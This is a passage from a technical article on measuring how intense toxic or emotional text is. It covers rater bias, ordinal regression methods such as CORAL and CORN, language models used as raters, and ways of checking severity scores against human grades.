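A Rasch model adjusts for a rater who is strict about everything, but not for one who is strict only about certain subjects. Sachdeva and colleagues cite evidence that raters were more likely to find elements of hate speech in comments about groups they belonged to. More than 80% of the raters for the hate-speech corpus identified as white, so its scores may reflect little of how the targets of racist comments see those comments. All of Ruddit's raters lived in the United States. Hada and colleagues stress that the scores reflect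 the majority's view and aren't the only correct ones.

Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online*, describe how international differences in perceived severity affect moderation, using the example of a moderator in Hyderabad who has to review a post from Austin. No scaling method can settle whose standards should apply, but researchers can publish the individual ratings, as Hada and colleagues did, so that a platform can see where groups differ before it chooses.

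### Is level 4 twice level 2?

Like Azure's severity levels, the numbers on a rating scale only show an order, so averaging them assumes that all steps are equal. Averaging can still work well, and Kiritchenko and Mohammad got better results from the mean of their ratings than from the median.

Rasch scores have equal steps in the sense that each increase of 1 in θ multiplies the odds of the higher of two neighbouring ratings by about 2.7. Kennedy and colleagues compare their scale to temperature. A day at 20°C isn't twice as hot as a day at 10°C, because the zero point is a convention, and a Rasch score of 4 likewise doesn't mean twice as much of the property as a score of 2. If researchers added 10 to every θ, those scores would become 14 and 12, and the model would fit equally well after a matching change to its other terms.

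The equal steps also describe how people rate comments, not how much suffering the comments cause, so they can't replace a platform's harm weights.

### Raters' own confidence

Human ratings of intensity may confuse intensity with confidence, as can happen when classifier scores are used to measure intensity. Troiano, Padó and Klinger (2021), in *Emotion Ratings*, had three raters judge 700 sentences from sources such as blogs, novels and television. The raters decided whether each sentence was emotional and rated their confidence in that decision from 1 to 3. For sentences they considered emotional, they also rated the emotion's strength from 1 to 3.

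All three raters called 304 of the sentences emotional. Across these sentences, the Spearman correlations between each rater's confidence and intensity ratings were 0.50, 0.58 and 0.64. No rater gave a sentence both the highest intensity and the lowest confidence. Troiano and colleagues therefore ask whether models trained on intensity ratings predict intensity or how confident people felt.

The correlation alone isn't enough to answer that question. Strong emotions may simply be easier to recognise, as the threshold model predicts when texts are equally ambiguous, and in that case the intensity ratings could be good. But raters may also give a sentence a higher intensity because they feel sure about it, and using the same three-point scale for both questions could encourage this. There were only three raters, all master's students in their twenties, so it is also unclear how well the result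 applies to other people.

The raters could separate confidence from intensity in some cases. They were all fully confident that a small-talk remark about someone's interesting life was emotional, and they all gave it the lowest intensity. A text that is intense but ambiguous is a harder test, such as the film review by the viewer who still can't talk after the ending. Comparing texts instead of grading them doesn't remove the problem, since a rater who has to pick the most offensive of four comments may pick the one they are most sure is offensive.

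Troiano and colleagues suggest instructing raters to distinguish confidence from intensity. To check whether this works, researchers could write pairs of texts about the same event, one with an ambiguous remark and the other with the same remark plus context that clarifies its meaning without making it stronger. If the added context raises both raters' confidence and their intensity ratings, the intensity ratings probably partly reflect confidence.

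## Training and checking models that predict intensity

Graded labels help only if training uses the grades. Suppose moderators have graded 10,000 comments as 0 (harmless), 1 (mild), 2 (serious) or 3 (extreme). A developer who merges levels 1 to 3 into "toxic" will train only a yes/no classifier. Treating the four levels as unrelated classes also wastes information, because ordinary cross-entropy depends only on the probability the model assigns to the correct level. *Deep Neural Networks for Rank-Consistent Ordinal Regression Based On Conditional Probabilities* (Shi, Cao and Raschka, 2021) gives the example of a patient with a severe disease. Cross-entropy penalizes a prediction of "none" as much as a prediction of "moderate", although "none" is much further from the truth.

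### Predicting a number

The simplest alternative is regression. The model returns a number f(x) for each text, and training minimises the squared difference between that number and the grade y:

loss = (y − f(x))²

Suppose a model predicts 2.5 for a mild comment graded 1. The squared error is 2.25, and training pulls the prediction down. With a yes/no label, training would keep pushing the same comment's logit up, however high it already was. Training on graded labels can therefore lower a score that is too high, even when the text belongs to the class.

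If a model cannot distinguish between several comments with different grades, predicting their average grade gives the lowest squared error. For four such comments graded 1, 1, 2 and 3, the average is 1.75.

Regression suits continuous scores, such as those from best–worst scaling or a Rasch model. When the labels are ordered levels, regression treats all steps between them as equal, so it penalizes mistaking a harmless comment for a mild one as much as mistaking a serious one for an extreme one.

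### Predicting ordered levels

A cumulative model uses the order of the levels without assuming that the steps are equal. It also calculates one number f(x) for each text, but it learns a cut-off τₖ between each level k and the next:

P(level ≤ k | x) = sigmoid(τₖ − f(x))

The probability that a text is above level k is therefore sigmoid(f(x) − τₖ). With cut-offs of 0, 2 and 4, three comments might look like this:

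| f(x) | Above 0 | Above 1 | Above 2 | Mean level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 2.36 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 2.86 |

The mean level is the sum of the three probabilities. As f(x) rises from 4 to 6, the probability that the comment is toxic at all barely changes because it is already close to 1, but the probability that it is extreme rises from 0.50 to 0.88.

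A neural network can be trained to predict intensity by answering a yes/no question for each cut-off, such as whether a comment is above level 0, above level 1 or above level 2. If it learns the answers separately, they can contradict each other. For example, it might give a comment a 0.5 probability of being above level 0 and a 0.6 probability of being above level 1, even though any comment above level 1 is also above level 0.

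*Rank consistent ordinal regression for neural networks with application to age estimation* (Cao, Mirjalili and Raschka, 2019) presents a method called CORAL that prevents this. All the questions share the same weights and differ only in an added constant. Cao and colleagues prove that training puts the constants in the right order. Roughly, this is because every comment above level 1 is also above level 0, so the question about level 0 has at least as many "yes" labels. In tests on estimating people's ages from photographs, CORAL's errors were substantially smaller than those of a network whose answers could contradict each other.

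### Using the whole distribution

A cumulative model gives a probability for each level, and so does a softmax with one output per level. A developer can turn these probabilities into a single score by taking their mean. Here are two comments that a perfectly calibrated yes/no classifier couldn't tell apart:

| Comment | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Above 0 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
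| Veiled threat | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Petty sneer | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

The threat and the sneer each have a 0.9 probability of being toxic. The mean intensity is 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.9 for the threat and 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.0 for the sneer.

The mean also corrects the order of the plain insult and the polite call to remove rights. With the two cut-offs from that example, the mean level is 0.994 + 0.006 = 1.00 for the insult and 0.84 + 0.63 = 1.47 for the call.

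A platform with its own harm weights can apply them to the distribution, as with AssemblyAI's three severity levels. With weights of 0, 1, 3 and 10 for the four levels, the threat's expected harm is 4.4 and the sneer's is 1.1, a much larger gap than between their means of 1.9 and 1.0. The mean already includes the chance that a comment is harmless. To avoid counting that chance twice, a platform that multiplies severity by the probability of a violation should first divide the threat's mean by 0.9, which gives 2.1.

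CORAL can't represent both the threat and the sneer correctly. Because the questions share their weights, two comments with the same probability of being above level 0 must have the same f(x), and so the same probability for every level. If a developer fitted CORAL to these two comments alone, it would get the means right but put the probabilities of being toxic at 0.98 and 0.82. The fitted model would be fine for ranking comments by severity, but not for deciding which to remove automatically.

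Shi and colleagues avoid this restriction with CORN, which estimates the probability that a comment is above level 0, then the probability that it is above level 1 given that it is above level 0, and so on. For the threat, these probabilities are 0.9, 0.78 and 0.43. Multiplying the first two gives a 0.7 probability of being above level 1, and multiplying all three gives a 0.3 probability of being extreme. The products cannot increase from one level to the next, so the questions don't need to share weights.

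CORN clearly outperformed CORAL in Shi and colleagues' experiments, which included estimating ages from photographs. But CORN trains its later questions on fewer examples. If only 300 of the 10,000 comments are serious and 50 are extreme, it trains the last question on 350 comments. CORAL might do better in that case, since it only has to learn one more constant for that question. *Ordinality in Discrete-level Question Difficulty Estimation* (2025) discusses both methods for a text task, predicting how difficult a question is.

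### Asking a language model

People who have no graded examples can ask a general-purpose language model to rate a text or to choose the more intense of two texts. Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, tested these approaches on three collections of American political texts. People had compared 334 survey answers about immigration for fear or worry, 935 campaign advertisements for negativity, and 3,499 statements from congressional hearings for grandstanding. Licht and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model to these comparisons and used the resulting scores as the reference.

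They tested four ways of scoring a text:

- The language model gives a rating from 1 to 9.
- The language model compares pairs of texts, and a Bradley–Terry model turns its choices into scores.
- The researchers take the probabilities the language model gives to the number tokens 1 to 9 and calculate their mean.
- A model learns from human comparisons, in the same way as a reward model.

Direct ratings bunched around a few numbers. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, rated most of the advertisements 1 or 8, while the reference scores were spread along the scale. The weighted mean can separate texts that get the same direct rating. Suppose a model gives two texts a 0.6 probability of being a 6, and puts the remaining 0.4 on 5 for one text and on 8 for the other. Both get a direct rating of 6, but their weighted means are 5.6 and 6.8. This method also uses the model's confidence, but in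 each degree of the property rather than in its presence.

The table shows Spearman correlations with the reference scores on 100 held-out texts from each collection. Qwen 2.5 is a language model with 72 billion parameters, and its instructions included five examples. DeBERTa is a much smaller model.

| Method | Fear | Negativity | Grandstanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, comparisons | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.56 |
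| Qwen 2.5, weighted mean | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| DeBERTa, trained on 500 pairs | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| DeBERTa, trained on 2,000 pairs | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| DeBERTa, trained on all available pairs | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.78 |

Comparisons gave better measurements than direct ratings. Weighted means generally ranked texts even better, and they need only one question per text. However, when Licht and colleagues measured distance from the reference scores instead of ranking, Qwen's comparisons had smaller errors than its weighted means for fear and grandstanding. This may be partly because a Bradley–Terry model produced both the comparison scores and the reference scores.

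Training DeBERTa on a few thousand comparisons worked at least as well as prompting when measuring fear and grandstanding, and nearly as well when measuring negativity. Licht and colleagues also trained it by regression on the reference scores, but this required more data and gave less stable errors. A team that has collected comparisons can therefore train on them without first converting them into scores.

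A model can rank items well and still space its scores badly. When given no examples, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5 ranked the advertisements almost equally well, with correlations of 0.89 and 0.91. But on a scale from 0 to 1, Llama's typical error was 0.29, compared with 0.13 for Qwen. Llama usually put nearly all its probability on one rating, so taking the mean did little to spread out its scores.

The human reference scores were sometimes less accurate than Qwen's. Licht and colleagues chose 60 pairs of survey answers that the two sets of scores ranked in opposite orders, and showed them to four people who didn't know which order came from which method. The majority preferred Qwen's order for 41 pairs and the reference order for 1, and the other 18 had no clear winner. Two of the four people were among the researchers, but the large margin suggests that noise in the reference scores lowered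 Qwen's correlation with them.

In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had language models judge which of two chatbot responses was better. The mean of a model's probability distribution over answers was more accurate than its most likely answer in 92 of 120 comparisons. As in Constitutional AI, written reasoning before the answer makes the probabilities less informative. When a small Llama model rated responses one at a time, leaving out the reasoning raised the accuracy of the mean from 72.7% to 79.3%, but that of the most likely rating only from 69.6% to 72.2%.

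Some commercial services return probabilities for only a limited number of tokens. GPT-4o's interface returned the 20 most likely tokens, and Licht and colleagues found that at least one of the nine ratings was missing from them for more than 90% of texts. The missing ratings usually have very low probabilities, so they should hardly affect the mean, and GPT-4o ranked the advertisements about as well as Qwen did.

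Other work is more favourable to comparisons. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) cites an earlier study in which ChatGPT-3.5's comparisons of question difficulty had a Spearman correlation of 0.404, compared with 0.183 for direct judgements. Licht and colleagues also found that comparisons beat direct ratings. The earlier study's result suggests that comparisons are the safer choice if token probabilities aren't available.

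The drawback of comparisons is that they can take many more calls to a language model than ratings do. The experiment in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) used 32,000 calls for comparisons and 2,400 for ratings. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) describes a compromise in which a language model ranks each new text among a few reference texts whose known scores cover the whole scale. This limits the number of comparisons and ties the result to a fixed scale, which ordinary comparisons don't do.

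### How much ratings depend on the scale and the model

Language models' ratings can change a good deal for reasons unrelated to the text. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* compares 16 rating scales on five models, including GPT 5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite. The scales differed in how many points they had and whether they allowed fractions or negative numbers. The researchers converted all ratings to a range from 0 to 1 and divided that range into low, middle and high.

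Changing one feature of the scale moved a rating by about 0.10 on average and put about 20% of texts in a different category. For toxicity, between 29% and 40% of texts changed category. Negative numbers caused the most problems, apparently because the models used 0 to mean "not toxic". On a scale from −5 to 5, 0 is the midpoint, so it converts to moderate toxicity. Detailed scoring instructions made almost no difference. The simplest precaution is to use a scale that starts at 0 for toxicity and to check that important results also hold on another scale.

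Models can also disagree when they score the same text on the same scale. Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, had seven inexpensive models score 1,946 company earnings calls on 13 measures. The average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.85 for sentiment but 0.52 across all the measures. One measure, the share of words that were specific names, dates or amounts, had explicit counting rules, yet its average correlation was 0.23. Newer and more powerful models agreed more, but substantial differences remained.

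Boustanifar and Mansouri also asked the models how confident they were in each score. Agreement was no better when both models reported high confidence, so it would be a mistake to keep only the confident ratings. Averaging the scores of all seven models helped more with ranking calls than with measuring absolute levels. By a common standard, the average ranked calls reliably on 10 of the 13 measures, but its absolute scores were reliable on only 5.

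### Checking an existing score

Whether a score comes from a yes/no classifier, a regression or a language model, anyone with access to some texts and a few careful raters can test how well it measures intensity:

1. Sample texts from the whole range of the score, for example 60 from each of ten bands. If most scores crowd near 0 or 1, use logits or ranks to define the bands.
2. Have at least three people grade the intensity of each text from written definitions, without seeing its score.
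3. Leave out the texts that the raters consider free of the property, and calculate the Spearman correlation between the scores and the average grades of the rest.
4. Repeat the calculation within bands of length, and separately for explicit and implicit texts.
5. Calculate the same correlations for a model that has learned from graded labels on other texts of the same kind.

Leaving out the harmless texts matters because a score can seem to track severity just by separating harmful texts from harmless ones, as with Yadav's correlation of 0.79. The raters' grades should determine which texts to leave out, because using the classifier's own threshold would remove the harmful texts that it missed.

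The check needs a fair number of harmful texts. With 200 of them, a measured correlation of 0.50 has a confidence interval of about 0.38 to 0.60. The intervals within each band are wider, so two or three bands are usually more practical than ten.

Comparing texts of similar length and explicitness helps to show what the score measures. If longer posts tend to be both more severe and higher-scoring, a correlation of 0.5 between score and severity among all harmful posts might fall almost to zero among posts of the same length, in which case the score would measure severity little better than a word count does. Licht and colleagues took a similar precaution when they rechecked pairs of survey answers, pairing only those of similar length.

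The model trained on graded labels indicates how much the existing score could be improved. If the score's correlation with the grades is 0.4 and the graded model's is 0.7, the texts contain information about intensity that the score misses. If both are 0.4, the grades may be too noisy to show a difference. Even a perfect measure would correlate with the average grades only at about the square root of their reliability, so a reliability of 0.64 limits the correlation to about 0.8.

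The results of such checks vary so much between tasks that a good result on one doesn't show that a model will do well on another. In *Modeling Attributional Style at Scale* (2026), a language model graded rewritten versions of people's accounts of events, and its correlations with the average human rating were between 0.92 and 0.97. The researchers had chosen texts from across the quality range, which makes high correlations easier to get. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), the correlation between people's ratings and a language model's was 0.575 for image-generation tasks but only 0.156 for invented acronyms.

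### Measures of accuracy and measures of degree

Developers usually report a classifier's area under the ROC curve (AUROC) and its calibration error. Neither can replace checking the scores against intensity, because neither uses any information about intensity. Suppose a toxicity classifier gives a mild insult 0.95 and a death threat 0.60. Swapping the two scores wouldn't change the AUROC, which depends only on how often toxic texts score above non-toxic ones. It wouldn't change the calibration error either, because the share of toxic texts at each score would stay the same. Even reversing the order of all the toxic texts by swapping their scores would leave both numbers unchanged.

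If a model predicts levels, its developers should also report how far its predictions are from the correct levels. Mean absolute error is the average distance, while quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) gives large errors extra weight. A model that rates every text one level too high has a perfect rank correlation but a mean absolute error of 1. A platform that used this model to remove everything at level 3 would remove texts that belong at level 2.

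Mean absolute error can be low for a useless model if most texts are at the same level. Suppose that out of 100 comments, 10 are at level 0, 70 at level 1, 15 at level 2 and 5 at level 3. A program that always answers "level 1" has a mean absolute error of only 0.35, but a QWK of 0. Reporting the error separately for each level also helps, because it shows that the program is off by 2 on the level 3 comments.

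Both measures treat the steps between levels as equal, and a single overall figure can hide differences between properties. In *Rolling With Resistance* (2026), a study of AI counsellors, three people with counselling training graded 96 items without seeing a language model's scores. The QWK between the model's scores and the median human grade was 0.54 for how well a reply responded to the client's feelings and 0.38 for how well it kept to the goal of the session.

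### Predictions near the middle

Models trained on graded labels tend to avoid the ends of the scale. With squared error, this happens because the model learns to predict the average grade of similar texts. Suppose the average grade is 1 and a model's predictions explain half of the variance in the grades. If the relationship is roughly linear, texts graded 3 get an average prediction of 2. A platform that acted only on predictions of 3 or more would miss most of the texts graded 3, so it should choose the threshold from graded examples or use the predicted probability of level 3.

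A model has less evidence about some texts than others, and its predictions for those texts stay closer to the average. This can put texts in the wrong order, which wouldn't happen if every prediction moved towards the average by the same proportion. For example, an oddly worded death threat might get a 1.8 while an obvious, serious insult gets a 2. This error is a milder form of the problem with confidence scores, and more graded examples of unusual wording should reduce it.

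Language models also avoid extreme ratings, even when they haven't been trained on squared error. *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (2026) describes this as a regular feature of their numerical scores. The researchers who compared 32,000 calls with 2,400 found that ratings clustered between 5 and 7 on a scale from 0 to 10, and had to add an instruction against middling ratings.

### New kinds of text

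A model that works on one kind of text may not work on another. Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, studied yes/no classifiers that choose web pages for training language models. A classifier trained on four Nordic languages ranked French pages much as a French classifier did, with a Spearman correlation of 0.88. But the 90th percentile of its scores was only 0.027, so a threshold of 0.5 would have rejected nearly every page.

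The ranking can change as well. The correlation fell to 0.71 for a classifier trained on Romance languages other than French, though that classifier also learned from a different reference collection, which may explain part of the drop. Graded labels don't obviously protect against either problem. A severity model trained on forum insults has learned little about what makes instructions for a poison more dangerous, so its developers would need to repeat the check on those instructions before using it on them.

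### Style and substance

Turki and colleagues couldn't tell whether their classifiers had learned to recognise good content or just the formatting of the reference texts. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) tested the effect of style more directly, on models trained to reproduce 0-to-5 grades of how educational a web page is. The best known of these models, FineWeb-Edu, learned from a large Llama model's grades.

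Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information and change only the presentation. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the averages of two similar models rose from about 1.2 to 1.6. Depending on the scoring model, about 5% to 7% of the pages went from a score of 2 or lower to passing a threshold of 3. FineWeb-Edu's average score rose in all 26 subject areas the researchers examined.

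Some of the increase may be deserved, since a well-organised page is easier to learn from. To measure how much, people would have to grade both versions of each page. But the grades the models learned from also seem too high. When three people graded each of 100 pages using the same instructions, their average was 0.77 points lower than Llama's. The researchers picked pages whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller for ordinary pages.

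A severity model could make the same mistake by giving crude wording a higher score than a calm description of something worse. Developers can test for this by changing style and substance separately. *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style* (2025) uses a similar design. A language model writes several abstracts about the same research in the voices of different characters, so only the rhetoric should vary.

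To test a severity model, one set of texts could express each threat both crudely and politely. Another set could change only the act, so that a threat to slap someone becomes a threat to stab them. People would grade all the versions without seeing the model's scores. If swearing changes the model's scores much more than the human grades, and switching from slapping to stabbing changes the scores much less than the grades, the model has learned style at the expense of severity.
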